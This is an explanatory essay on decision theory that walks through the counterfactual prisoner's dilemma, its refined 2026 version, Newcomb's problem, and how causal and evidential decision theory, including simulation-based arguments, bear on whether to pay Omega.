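# The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma: Cooperating with the Self Who Saw the Other Side of the Coin

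## The prisoner's dilemma, copies and predictors

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. A predictor called Omega flips a coin, tells you how it landed and asks you for $100. It pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. You gain $9,900 if you would pay after either result, and nothing if you would refuse after either result. Handing over the money never causes the reward, which depends only on Omega's prediction about the other result.

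Chris Leong and another forum writer, Cousin_It, independently came up with the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which Leong restates in the forum post *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Most of its parts are older and come from the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle about boxes called Newcomb's problem, and a 1979 argument that these two are the same puzzle.

### The ordinary dilemma

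A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a moderate sentence. If both keep silent, they face only a minor charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who ran an experiment with it at the Rand Corporation in 1950. It attributes the story about prisoners to the mathematician Albert Tucker.

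The table shows your prison sentence in each case, using the figures from Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Your partner faces the same table with the roles swapped.

| | Partner keeps silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| You keep silent | 1 year (R, the reward) | 8 years (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| You confess | 0 years (T, the temptation) | 5 years (P, the punishment) |

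Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting", and use the same terms in every version of the dilemma. A symmetric two-player game is a prisoner's dilemma when each player ranks the four outcomes T > R > P > S, from best to worst. Only the order matters, so the prosecutor could double every prison sentence without changing the problem.

If your partner keeps silent, you get one year for silence and none for confessing. If your partner confesses, you get eight years for silence and five for confessing. You should confess either way because you get a shorter sentence, so theorists say that confessing dominates silence. But your partner can reason the same way, and if you both confess, you each serve five years when you could have served one.

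You need to know only your own payoffs to make this argument. You don't even need to know whether your partner is rational. The argument does assume that your partner's choice stays fixed while you compare the two entries in a column, which is hard to dispute when your partner is a stranger.

### Playing against a copy

Suppose the other prisoner is an exact replica of you, so alike that the two of you necessarily do the same thing. This rules out the two outcomes in which one of you goes free and the other serves eight years. You will each serve one year if you keep silent and five if you confess, which is why many people would cooperate here even if they would defect against a stranger.

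The argument against cooperating is that your replica is in another cell and nothing you do affects it. Whatever it does, you serve less time by confessing, as before.

John Leslie (1991) defended cooperation. In his example, an exact double of you lives in another half of the universe. If you want a bird killed there, you need only throw a stone at the matching bird here, because your double cannot fail to throw one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing", which is not true causation but guarantees the result just as well. Schwarz disagrees sharply, and in the blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* counts the dilemma with a twin among the cases where a theory that favours cooperation is "insane". Both agree that the double will do the same as you and that no signal passes between you and the double, but they disagree about which of these facts should guide the choice.

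The dispute arises even if the prisoners are not exactly alike. In a version in Schwarz's textbook, you are 80% confident that your partner will choose as you do. You should then expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if you keep silent, and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years if you confess. With these prison terms, silence gives the lower expected time whenever the chance of a match is above two-thirds. A defender of confession can accept these figures and still object that the 80% reflects how alike you are, and that your choice has no effect on your partner's.

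### Newcomb's problem and Lewis's argument

Newcomb's problem replaces the copy with a predictor. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. You face a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected you to take both.

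The two arguments about the replica apply almost unchanged to Newcomb's problem. The first favors taking one box, because one-boxers nearly always leave with $1 million and two-boxers with $1,000. The second favors taking both, because the million is already either there or not, and in both cases the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the one.

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), David Lewis argues that calling the two puzzles related understates the connection. He first restates the prisoners' payoffs in money. Each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the thousand. A prisoner therefore gets $1,001,000 if only he takes the thousand, $1,000,000 if both leave it, $1,000 if both take it, and $0 if only the other takes it. This ranking of outcomes makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

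In both the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem, you can take a thousand and may also get a million, but nothing you do now can affect whether you get the million. Only the condition for the million differs. In Newcomb's problem, you get it if the predictor predicts that you will leave the thousand, and in the dilemma, you get it if the other prisoner leaves their thousand.

Lewis then removed this difference in stages. The being does not have to make its prediction beforehand, since early timing is only one way to ensure that your choice cannot influence it. Nobody even has to form a belief about you, as long as the million depends on some process whose result could support a prediction. The best such process is simulation, in which someone puts a replica of you in a replica of your predicament and watches what it does. The replica can be a poor one, and the most readily available is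 your fellow prisoner, who is in the same predicament. So the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

Leaving the thousand can have the higher expected value even if the replica is a poor one. Suppose the replica matches your choice with probability p, whichever choice you make. Leaving the thousand then has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking it has an expected value of (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Leaving it is better when p is above 0.5005, which is barely better than chance. Lewis concluded that real prisoner's dilemmas, which are common, are the most down-to-earth Newcomb problems we have.

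The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez for arguments that the two puzzles differ in important ways. For the coin game, though, the useful part of Lewis's paper is the step from predictor to replica. If a forecast of your behaviour can play the same role as a copy of you, then a single agent facing a predictor can be in something very like a prisoner's dilemma without a second prisoner. The fit is imperfect because Lewis's replica faces the same situation as you, whereas Omega forecasts what you would do after hearing a different result.

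### Causal and evidential decision theory

Lewis held that a prisoner should take the thousand however alike the prisoners are, and that one should take both boxes however reliable the predictor is, so he did not see the comparison as a reason to cooperate. This verdict and its opposite come from two general theories of choice.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. To score an act A, you go through the possible states of the world S, multiply the value of doing A in each state by the probability of that state *given that you do A*, and add up:

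V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × value(A, S)

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Here the states must be ones that your act cannot influence, and each keeps the same probability whichever act you are considering:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × value(A, S)

If you trust a predictor to be right 95% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value under EDT of 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000. Two-boxing has an expected value of 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000, so one-boxing is the better choice.

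Under CDT you start with some probability that the million is in the opaque box and hold it fixed when comparing your choices. Someone who expects to take both boxes might put it at 5%. One-boxing then has an expected value of $50,000 and two-boxing $51,000. At 95% the values are $950,000 and $951,000. The difference is always the $1,000 in the transparent box, whatever the probability, so under CDT you should take both.

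One-boxers often ask why two-boxers are not rich if two-boxing is so rational. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) observe in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that this argument has not been decisive. Two-boxers reply that the people who left with a million had a full box in front of them and could have had $1,001,000, while those who left with a thousand had an empty one and got as much as they could. In his textbook, Schwarz adds a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to do well. The friend will advise you to take both boxes whatever is inside, and it is odd to refuse advice when you already know what it would be.

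Nozick had a further worry about EDT, which Gardner published in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (*Scientific American*, 1974). A man knows that one of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in middle age, along with a heritable bent for scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick thought it would be "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the choice cannot change who his father is.

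The example shows that a correlation between an act and a bad state is not always a reason to avoid the act. It may not settle Newcomb's problem, though, and Nozick warned against deciding a hard case by pointing to an easy one that resembles it. One difference is that the gene is not a forecast of the son's reasoning, while a replica's choice comes from the same reasoning as yours. Functional decision theory (FDT), a later rival to both views, starts from links like the one between you and your replica.

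Opinion has stayed divided. Nozick sorted the first 148 letters from the magazine's readers and found 89 for one box and 37 for both. But in the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31% of professional philosophers favored one-boxing and 39% favored two-boxing, and among the 48 decision theorists in the sample the figures were 21% and 73%. An argument for paying Omega that assumed one-boxing would therefore rest on a premise most decision theorists reject.

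### Acts, policies and the self who heard the other result

Unlike in Newcomb's problem, in the coin game you learn something between hearing the rules and choosing, namely how the coin landed. Describing this requires some more terms, which can be explained with an example about an umbrella.

Suppose it rains on 30 days in 100. The morning forecast says "rain" on 20 of those 30 days and on 10 of the 70 dry days. Before you hear the forecast, your probability of rain is 30%. When you hear "rain", you rule out the 70 days on which the forecast says "dry". It rains on 20 of the remaining 30 days, so your probability rises to two-thirds. Updating means discarding the possibilities that an observation rules out and weighing your options by the probabilities that remain. An act is what you then do, such as carrying an umbrella or leaving it at home.

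The textbook chapter *Sequential Decisions*, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, defines a policy as a specification of what the agent should do "under all contingencies". A policy for carrying an umbrella therefore covers every possible forecast, including the ones you don't get that morning. With two forecasts and two acts, there are four policies: always carry the umbrella, never carry it, follow the forecast, or do the opposite of what it suggests.

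Suppose that carrying the umbrella loses 1 point and getting soaked loses 3. Over the 100 days, always carrying it loses 100 points and never carrying it loses 90. Following the forecast loses 60, with 30 from carrying the umbrella and 30 from the ten soakings on days wrongly forecast to be dry. Doing the opposite of the forecast loses 130. So the best policy, judged before any forecast, is to follow the forecast.

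After "rain", you lose 1 point if you carry the umbrella and 2 on average if you leave it, so you carry it. After "dry", you lose 1 if you carry it and about 0.4 on average if you leave it, so you leave it. Choosing a whole policy in advance leads to the same choices as deciding after you update, because what you would have done after "dry" doesn't affect how wet you get after "rain".

In Omega's game, though, what you receive after heads depends on what your policy would have you do after tails. An updateless agent weighs its options by the probabilities it held before the observation, and updateless decision theory (UDT) applies that idea to whole policies.

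The heads-self is the agent who hears heads, and the tails-self is the agent who hears tails. The coin lands only once, so only one of them gets to choose. The other is a counterfactual self, meaning the agent as it would have been, with the same aims and the same way of deciding, if it had heard the other result. The term can be used whether or not such a self exists anywhere. Someone who believes in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics may picture a person in another branch of reality, but the term can also be shorthand for a fact about you, like the fact that you would have left your umbrella at home if the forecast had been dry.

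Vladimir Nesov's 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging*, about a one-sided version of the coin game, assumes that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches, so that other branches don't affect the problem. One commenter on Leong's post sees no reason to care about the other self, because it does not exist. Leong replies that from the other self's point of view, you do not exist. Omega can run the game without settling whether the other self exists. It only needs to predict correctly what you would have done, and if it pays the $10,000, the money goes to the self in front of it.

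## The game stated exactly

Cousin_It is the forum name of Vladimir Slepnev. Slepnev and Leong both came up with the game in December 2019, during a discussion of the counterfactual mugging. In that one-sided problem, Omega asks you to pay after one result, and only the self who would have seen the other result could have gained. Leong had asked on 17 December why anyone should pay, according to the reference page on *Counterfactual Mugging* at LessWrong, the forum where most of this debate took place. Leong leaned towards paying but found fault with the usual arguments for it.

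Slepnev replied with a version of the mugging that treats heads and tails alike. Whichever way the coin lands, an agent who doesn't care about counterfactual selves gets nothing, while an agent who does care gets $9,900. Slepnev couldn't think of a situation in which the uncaring agent is certain to get more, and wrote, "To me that suggests the caring agent is more rational." Leong had stumbled on the same argument that morning and published it on 21 December.

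You can invent the reverse case if Omega may reward people for their motives, for example by giving $10,000 to anyone who doesn't care about counterfactual selves. But if the money depends only on what you would do after each result, Slepnev is right, at least about a caring agent who picks the policy with the best average payoff. Any policy that paid more after heads and more after tails would also have a higher average, so that agent would already have picked it.

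### The order of events

The 2019 wording left open when Omega makes its prediction. When Leong restated the original game in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, the new wording had Omega predict before you decide. The game then runs as follows:

1. Omega flips a coin.
2. Omega predicts what you would do if you heard the other result.
3. Omega tells you how the coin landed, explains the rules and asks you for $100.
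4. You pay or refuse.
5. Omega gives you $10,000 if it predicted at step 2 that you would pay, and nothing if it predicted that you would refuse.

Omega must make its prediction before you choose. If it waited until afterward, it could use your choice as a clue to what you would have done had the coin landed the other way. Paying might then help cause the reward, and there would be no puzzle.

The reference page adds that Omega predicts what you would do if the coin had landed the other way *and* Omega had told you so. You respond to what Omega tells you and may never see the coin.

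### What each policy earns

A policy here has two answers, one for heads and one for tails. Your answer to the result you hear determines whether you lose $100, and your answer to the other result determines whether you receive $10,000. The averages in this table assume a fair coin.

| Policy | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after either result | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
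| Pay after heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay after tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse after either result | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Being willing to pay after heads costs you $100 if the coin lands heads and earns you $10,000 if it lands tails. With a fair coin, this willingness is worth $4,950 on average, and being willing to pay after tails is worth the same.

The heads-self and the tails-self face a prisoner's dilemma. For the heads-self, the best outcome is to refuse when the tails-self would have paid, which gives $10,000 (the temptation). It gets $9,900 if both would pay (the reward) and nothing if both would refuse (the punishment). The worst outcome is to pay when the tails-self would have refused, which loses $100 (the sucker's payoff). So 10,000 > 9,900 > 0 > −100, which is the order a prisoner's dilemma requires, and the tails-self faces the same ranking. More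 generally, if Omega asks for c dollars and offers b, the four payoffs are b, b − c, 0 and −c, which fall in this order whenever b > c > 0.

Always paying guarantees $9,900, so it beats always refusing even if the coin is biased. A mixed policy's payoff depends on how the coin lands, so a large enough bias can favor it. If the chance of heads is above about 99.01%, paying only after tails has a higher average payoff than always paying.

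One reader asked Leong why someone who knows the coin landed heads shouldn't refuse to pay, but be someone who would have paid after tails, and so collect the $10,000 in the table. An agent with that policy would collect $10,000 after heads but lose $100 after tails, so before the flip it has only a half chance of succeeding. Leong thought that someone who waits for the result before deciding can't get the $10,000 at all. They refuse after heads because the coin has already landed, and they would refuse after tails for the same reason, so they get nothing.

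Unlike an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the game has only one player. When Leong (2020) called it symmetric in *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty*, a commenter objected that symmetry is a property of games with several players. Leong meant only that the game has the same rules for heads and tails, unlike the counterfactual mugging. When one prisoner cooperates and the other defects in an ordinary dilemma, both experience the result, whereas a mixed policy in the coin game, paying on only one side of the coin, leads either to a gain of $10,000 or to a loss of $100, and nobody experiences the other outcome.

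### The refined version

Leong published the refined version on 11 March 2026, according to LessWrong's *Decision theory* page. Ihor Kendiukhov's post *On The Independence Axiom*, published three days earlier, prompted the revision. Leong aimed it at decision-theoretic consequentialism, the principle that possibilities already ruled out should not affect a present choice.

Omega now asks for $1 and offers no reward. It flips the coin, predicts what you would have chosen after the other result, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It explains the scenario to you only after sealing the envelope. It tells you how the coin landed and what will happen next, then asks whether you will pay. After you decide, it opens the envelope. If it predicted that you would have refused, it does $1 million worth of damage to you.

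| Policy | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after either result | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Pay after heads only | −$1,000,001 | $0 | −$500,000.50 |
| Pay after tails only | $0 | −$1,000,001 | −$500,000.50 |
| Refuse after either result | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

This is again a prisoner's dilemma, since 0 > −1 > −1,000,000 > −1,000,001. If you add $1 million to every entry, you get the original game with a request of $1 and a prize of $1 million.

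Leong had found the original version less helpful for explaining the idea than hoped. The new version raises the amount at stake in the prediction from 100 times the request to a million times, so refusing saves you very little, while the same refusal by your other self costs you a fortune. Leong granted that the changes might seem trivial, but thought that small details affect whether a thought experiment spreads.

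With the new amounts, always paying is also the better policy even if Omega is a much worse predictor. Suppose its prediction is correct with probability q, whichever policy you have. In the original game, always paying earns 10,000q − 100 dollars on average and never paying earns 10,000(1 − q), so always paying is better when q is above 0.505. In the refined version, q only has to be above 0.5000005. Leong answered people who doubt that perfect predictors are possible by saying that a decision theory that fails with a perfect predictor probably has deeper problems. A more direct answer is that always paying beats never paying even when the predictor is far from perfect.

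Leong added the numbered list of steps because readers were losing track of who knows what and when. One reader pointed out that the wording didn't have Omega explain the rules to you. Without this, Omega would just be a stranger asking for a dollar. Leong corrected the wording and admitted that earlier edits had probably made it more confusing.

### What Omega has to compute

Omega must be right about what you would do in a situation that never arises. In some problems with perfect predictors, it is unclear whether there is any fact for the predictor to be right about. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, you are stranded in the desert, and a driver will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him when you get there. If you are someone who never pays, a perfect predictor will never give you a lift, so asking what you would do in town is asking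 about a situation that cannot occur.

Leong solves this by treating the agent as a map from inputs to outputs. Even if you could never be in town without having paid, the driver can ask how you would respond to an input that *describes* being in town. Omega can likewise give your decision procedure a description of the game in which the coin landed tails and check whether the output is to pay.

The coin game is easier to understand than the hitchhiker's problem. The driver leaves you in the desert if he predicts that you won't pay, but Omega asks for the money whatever it has predicted, so both situations are possible under any policy you choose.

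Omega does have to keep its prediction to itself. If it told each self what it had predicted about the other, the heads-self might pay only on hearing that the tails-self would pay, while the tails-self might pay only on hearing that the heads-self would refuse. Then no prediction could be correct. If Omega predicted that the tails-self would pay, the heads-self would pay, so the tails-self would refuse. If Omega predicted that the tails-self would refuse, the heads-self would refuse, so the tails-self would pay. The sealed envelope prevents this because neither self learns the prediction.

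Omega's task is also less demanding than some of the reasoning that decision theorists ask of the player. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, the forum writer jessicata (2026) argues that functional decision theory depends on "computational logical counterfactuals", and that these do not exist. Such a counterfactual is a claim about what would be the case if a program, given some input, produced a different output from the one it really produces. Omega doesn't need these counterfactuals, because it only has to find out what your decision procedure really does with an input you didn't receive, much as you can work out what a calculator would display for a sum nobody has entered.

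A commenter on the 2026 post raised a different difficulty. You might decide what to do by trying to predict Omega, and Omega would then have to work out what you will conclude about what Omega will conclude about you, which might never end. The commenter asked whether Omega is supposed to be immune to the halting problem. This is the problem of determining, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

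Leong suggested a time limit, after which Omega counts you as having refused. A faster Omega can then follow your reasoning up to the deadline and see what you have answered. The commenter replied that this changes the question to what an imperfect reasoner should do, which depends on the imperfections and is less illuminating. But you can work out both tables without simulating Omega, because it has told you its rule and the payoffs depend only on your own two answers. That makes the drawback less serious than it would be if you had to outthink Omega to play well.

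Another commenter doubted that anyone could come to believe they were facing such a predictor. Leong considered this an objection to the whole approach and asked for it to go in a separate post. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* stipulates that everyone knows Omega is absolutely honest and trustworthy. You could also be much less confident than that, because the comparison requires so little accuracy.

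### A coin that lands strangely

If physics is deterministic and the coin landed heads, it could have landed tails only if something had been different, such as the starting conditions or the laws of physics themselves. A commenter on the 2019 post imagined that Omega constructs the tails case crudely, by having the coin pick up extra spin from nowhere. Someone watching closely would see the impossible movement and realize they were in Omega's hypothetical.

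This person could pay only when the coin moves impossibly. The real coin always moves normally, so they would keep their $100. Omega would predict that they pay in the hypothetical, and would give them $10,000 whichever way the real coin landed. That beats the $9,900 from always paying, without the risk of the mixed policies in the table.

Leong replied that we can assume Omega flips the coin out of your sight. The commenter had already accepted that you should pay if you can't tell which case you are in. The refined version more or less includes this assumption, because Omega flips the coin first and speaks to you only later. The trick also fails if Omega works as Leong later described, by giving your decision procedure a description of what you would hear. Nothing in the sentence "The coin landed tails" reveals that the case is hypothetical.

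### Bribes and threats

The original game offers you money, while the refined version threatens you with harm. One commenter thought this could change the right answer. The commenter credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the originators of functional decision theory, with the view that you should go along with bribes but not with extortion. Accepting bribes makes people more likely to offer them, which is good for you, whereas giving in to extortion makes people more likely to try it.

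Leong accepted the point and added conditions: nobody will ever know what you did, you can't discourage Omega, and Omega will never do anything like this again. Refusing then has no deterrent value, and the damage is more like a natural hazard than a threat. These conditions work, but the original game didn't need them. An easier fix would be for Omega to ask for $1 and offer $1 million. The payoffs would be 1,000,000 > 999,999 > 0 > −1, which keeps the lopsided stakes and removes the threat.

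### The self who never existed

In an ordinary deal, your payment gets you what you paid for. In this game, a heads-self who pays still loses $100 in the original version, or $1,000,001 in the refined one, if the tails-self would have refused. The most persistent critic of the 2026 post began by asking how either version differs from an ordinary deal. To the critic, the original looked like paying $100 for a reward of $10,000, and the refined version like paying $1 to avoid $1 million of damage.

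Leong replied that the damage happens only in the hypothetical case, though each self's case is hypothetical to the other. Leong is right about the damage that depends on your answer, but the damage that depends on the other self's answer happens to you, which Leong did not make clear.

The critic concluded that nobody would ever suffer any damage, so you may as well keep your dollar. On this reasoning, Omega can't punish your other self, because that self doesn't exist. Omega also can't punish you for your other self's refusal, because that self never existed to receive a demand and refuse it.

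Another commenter answered that Omega would correctly predict this refusal and do the damage. The coin landed only one way, but Omega's prediction is still a fact in the story, and your way of making decisions leads to both that prediction and your choice. Someone who openly reasons as the critic did should therefore expect to lose $1 million. The critic then allowed that they might have misunderstood the problem, or that its wording might be at fault.

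This answer shows that the damage is real, but it does not yet show that you should hand over the dollar. The prediction is already in the envelope when Omega asks, and it is about what you would have done if you had heard the other result.

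## Causal and evidential reasons to pay

Suppose you learn that the coin landed heads in the original game, and Omega asks for your $100. Omega has already predicted what you would have done after tails. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you assign some probability r to its having predicted payment and keep r fixed while you compare your options. Paying has an expected value of 10,000r − 100 dollars and refusing has an expected value of 10,000r dollars, so refusing is $100 better whatever r is. The same calculation applies after tails. An agent who follows CDT therefore refuses after either result, Omega predicts this, and the agent receives nothing.

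CDT's advice is not always this steady. In an example from Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has predicted where he will be. The more he leans towards one city, the better the other looks. In the coin game, leaning towards refusal may lower your estimate of r, but under CDT, refusing is still worth $100 more than paying.

The causal case for refusing is in one way stronger than the case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If Newcomb's predictor is perfect, nobody leaves with $1,001,000, so one-boxers can object that two-boxers are reasoning about a prize no one can win. In the coin game, Omega predicts what you would have done if the coin had landed the other way, not what you will do now. Someone who would pay only after tails can therefore refuse after heads and collect $10,000 without Omega having made a mistake.

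A defender of CDT still has to explain why people who refuse to pay end up with less. One reader of *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* thought CDT "vulnerable but not dominated", and wondered what the new version should teach people who already know that they lose to Omega. The reply that two-boxers give to the same complaint in Newcomb's problem also applies here. People who leave with $9,900 could have had $10,000 by refusing to pay, while people who leave with nothing could only have lost $100 by paying.

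CDT recommends binding yourself to pay if you can do so before Omega makes its prediction, because your promise would cause the prediction. Once Omega has made the prediction, a promise can no longer affect it, so a CDT agent refuses to pay, even if it hasn't yet learned how the coin landed.

### You might be the simulation

For the causal argument for paying, suppose Omega makes its prediction by simulating you, telling the simulation the coin result that did not occur, and observing whether the simulation pays. The simulation cannot tell that it is a simulation. So when you hear "heads", you may be the real you after the coin landed heads, or the simulation that Omega is running because the coin landed tails.

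If you are real, paying costs you $100 and brings you nothing. If you are the simulation, you have no real money to lose, and by paying you cause Omega to give $10,000 to the real tails-self. Let s be your probability of being the simulation, and suppose that you care about the real self's money as if it were your own. The expected gain from paying is then

10,000s − 100(1 − s)

This is positive when s is above 100/10,100 = 1/101, which is just under 1%. When s is one half, the gain is $5,000 − $50 = $4,950.

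With a fair coin, the natural value for s is one half. However the coin lands, there is one real self and one simulation, and exactly one of them hears "heads". If the coin lands heads with probability h, s is 1 − h, and paying after heads is worthwhile as long as h is below 100/101, or about 99.01%. The cutoff is the same for someone choosing a policy before the flip.

The calculation needs more care if Omega runs more than one simulation. If it runs two and follows the answer of one picked at random, your probability of being a simulation rises to two-thirds, but each simulation controls the prediction only half the time. The gain is 2/3 × 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/3 × $100 = $3,300, and paying is worthwhile at the same stakes as with one simulation. If you leave out the factor of 1/2, you can conclude that it is worth paying $101 for a prize of $100, because 2/3 × $100 is more than 1/3 × $101,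 even though that policy loses money on average.

Scott Aaronson (in 2005) and Radford Neal (in 2006) applied this idea to Newcomb's problem. A mathematics student later arrived at it independently and described it in the forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*. One reader objected that a CDT agent cannot treat its choice as affecting a prediction that Omega has already made. The student replied that the simulation's choice comes before the prediction and causes it in the ordinary way, while the real person's choice comes afterwards and has no effect on it, and that the agent doesn't know which of these choices it is making.

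Another commenter compared uncertainty about being a simulation to knowing that you descend from someone famous without knowing whether you are the grandchild or the great-grandchild. You can still reason about causes and effects without knowing which you are, and I see no reason why the simulation case should be different.

### What the simulation must be like

The argument assumes that Omega predicts you by simulating you, and that the simulation's experiences are so like yours that you might be the simulation. The student's post defends the link between prediction and simulation with the example of someone who tries to choose at random in their head. Their choice depends on so much of the brain's state that a predictor who left most of it out would do badly.

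This argument may be right about near-perfect prediction. But always paying beats never paying even if Omega is right just over half the time, and Omega might manage that with a questionnaire. A questionnaire has no experience of hearing "heads", so you would have no reason to suspect that you are part of Omega's prediction.

You can have reason to pay under CDT without being sure that Omega uses simulations. If you give this a probability of m, and weight the possible hearers of "heads" by how many of each kind you expect there to be, your probability of being a simulation is m/(1 + m). This is above 1/101 if m is above 1%. If you learn for certain that Omega uses some other method, though, you should go back to refusing under CDT. This is odd if the other method is equally accurate, because every policy then earns the same as before.

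The simulated self must also care about the real one. Omega may switch the simulation off as soon as it answers, leaving it no chance to spend anything. If you want money only for the self now deciding, paying gains you nothing if you are the simulation and costs you $100 if you are real. At even odds, you expect to lose $50. The student admitted that the theory might fail here, but thought anyone designing an agent would want its simulations to care about the real agent. A designer probably would, but that gives a selfish player no reason to pay.

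The argument that you may be a simulation also requires you to doubt what Omega has told you. A simulation that hears "heads" hears something false, because the coin landed tails. If you trust Omega completely, you therefore know that the coin landed heads and that you are not the simulation. If you doubt Omega, you would be paying because the coin may really have landed tails. The argument, which also applies to the counterfactual mugging, therefore gives you no reason to care about a result that you have ruled out.

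### When CDT leads to the best policy

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study the limits of this approach. For Newcomb's problem with even odds of being the simulation, they calculate that one-boxing is better under CDT by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. They then look for a general result about self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about your place in a situation, such as whether you are the real agent or a copy.

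They consider a policy most successful if it has the highest expected payoff in advance, given that you have it. This is an evidential standard. Under CDT, if a predictor based its prediction on your DNA at birth, you should still plan at any later time to take both boxes, because your plan could not affect the prediction.

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already shown in 1997 that, for exact copies, the policy that is best in advance is compatible with CDT if you follow generalised thirding. Under this rule, your probability of being in a given position is proportional to the number of copies you expect there. A rival rule, halfing, sometimes gives different probabilities. Suppose Newcomb's predictor tosses a coin, then either fills the box at random or simulates you and follows the simulation's choice. The predictor will be right 75% of the time, and your probability of being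 the simulation is a third under thirding and a quarter under halfing. In Omega's game with one simulation and a fair coin, both rules give one half.

Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and twins that are not exact copies. They describe each one by a function from your probability of choosing an act to the probability that the predictor or twin will act in a certain way. If the function is differentiable, meaning roughly that it has no jumps or sharp corners, there are self-locating beliefs under which CDT permits the policy that is best in advance. Here, CDT "permits" a policy if, when you expect to follow it, no other act looks better than the ones it prescribes. These self-locating beliefs give more weight to predictors and twins that respond more strongly to your policy.

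CDT may also permit worse policies. In one example, Dorothea is in a prisoner's dilemma with her twin, Theodora. Theodora wakes twice and has to choose each time. A drug stops her from remembering the first awakening, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. In one version, Theodora behaves as if, on each awakening, she simulated Dorothea three times, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea should be 6/7 confident that she is a simulation.

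CDT permits Dorothea to defect every time, or to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36 or 0.88. Judged in advance, 0.88 is her best policy and 0.36 is her worst. CDT permits 0.36 because a small change in the probability makes almost no difference at the bottom of a smooth curve, just as at the top.

The coin game does not have this problem. Suppose you pay with probability h after heads and t after tails, and Omega predicts payment with the same probabilities. Your average payoff is then 4,950(h + t) dollars, which rises whenever h or t rises. So under the version of the theorem that allows for several observations, CDT permits only the policy of paying after both results.

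This version of the theorem assesses your answer to heads while holding your answer to tails fixed. The simulation argument therefore works even if your two answers are unrelated, because paying after heads benefits the real tails-self, whatever that self decides.

The result can fail if the predictor's response changes abruptly with your probability of paying. Omega might, for example, reward only people who are certain to pay, and give nothing to someone who would pay 99 times in 100. Cooper and colleagues construct a problem with such a jump, in which CDT forbids the best policy under any reasonable self-locating beliefs. They call your beliefs reasonable if you give some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, expect such a copy to be likelier to do what you choose, and give no probability to being somewhere you could never be. Their positive results also assume that whenever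 a copy or predictor acts at random, it does so independently of its other choices.

The theorem shows that suitable beliefs exist, but not that you should hold them. The paper suggests that you might identify with anything sure to act as you do, whether or not it is a simulation. This has some appeal for a perfect copy but is harder to accept for a predictor that merely responds to your policy. The formulas also allow infinitely many sets of weights in any one problem, and someone not already looking to justify paying would have little reason to choose any particular one.

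### How much your answer tells you about the other one

Evidential decision theory (EDT) offers a reason to pay that doesn't depend on doubting who you are. After hearing heads, let p be the probability that the tails-self would pay given that you pay now, and let q be the probability that it would pay given that you refuse. If Omega is a perfect predictor, the values are:

V(pay) = 10,000p − 100

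V(refuse) = 10,000q

So under EDT you should pay if p − q > 0.01. You can accept that the coin landed heads and still reach this result. The tails-self's answer matters only because Omega's prediction of it determines what you, the heads-self, receive.

Now suppose Omega is right with probability a, whichever answer the tails-self would give. If you pay, Omega has predicted payment with probability ap + (1 − a)(1 − p), which simplifies to (1 − a) + (2a − 1)p. If you refuse, you replace p with q. The difference between the two is (2a − 1)(p − q), so you should pay if

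(2a − 1)(p − q) > 0.01

For example, suppose p is 0.8, q is 0.3 and Omega is right 90% of the time. If you pay, the chance of the reward is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74, and your expected payoff is $7,400 − $100 = $7,300. If you refuse, the chance is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34, and your expected payoff is $3,400, which is $3,900 less.

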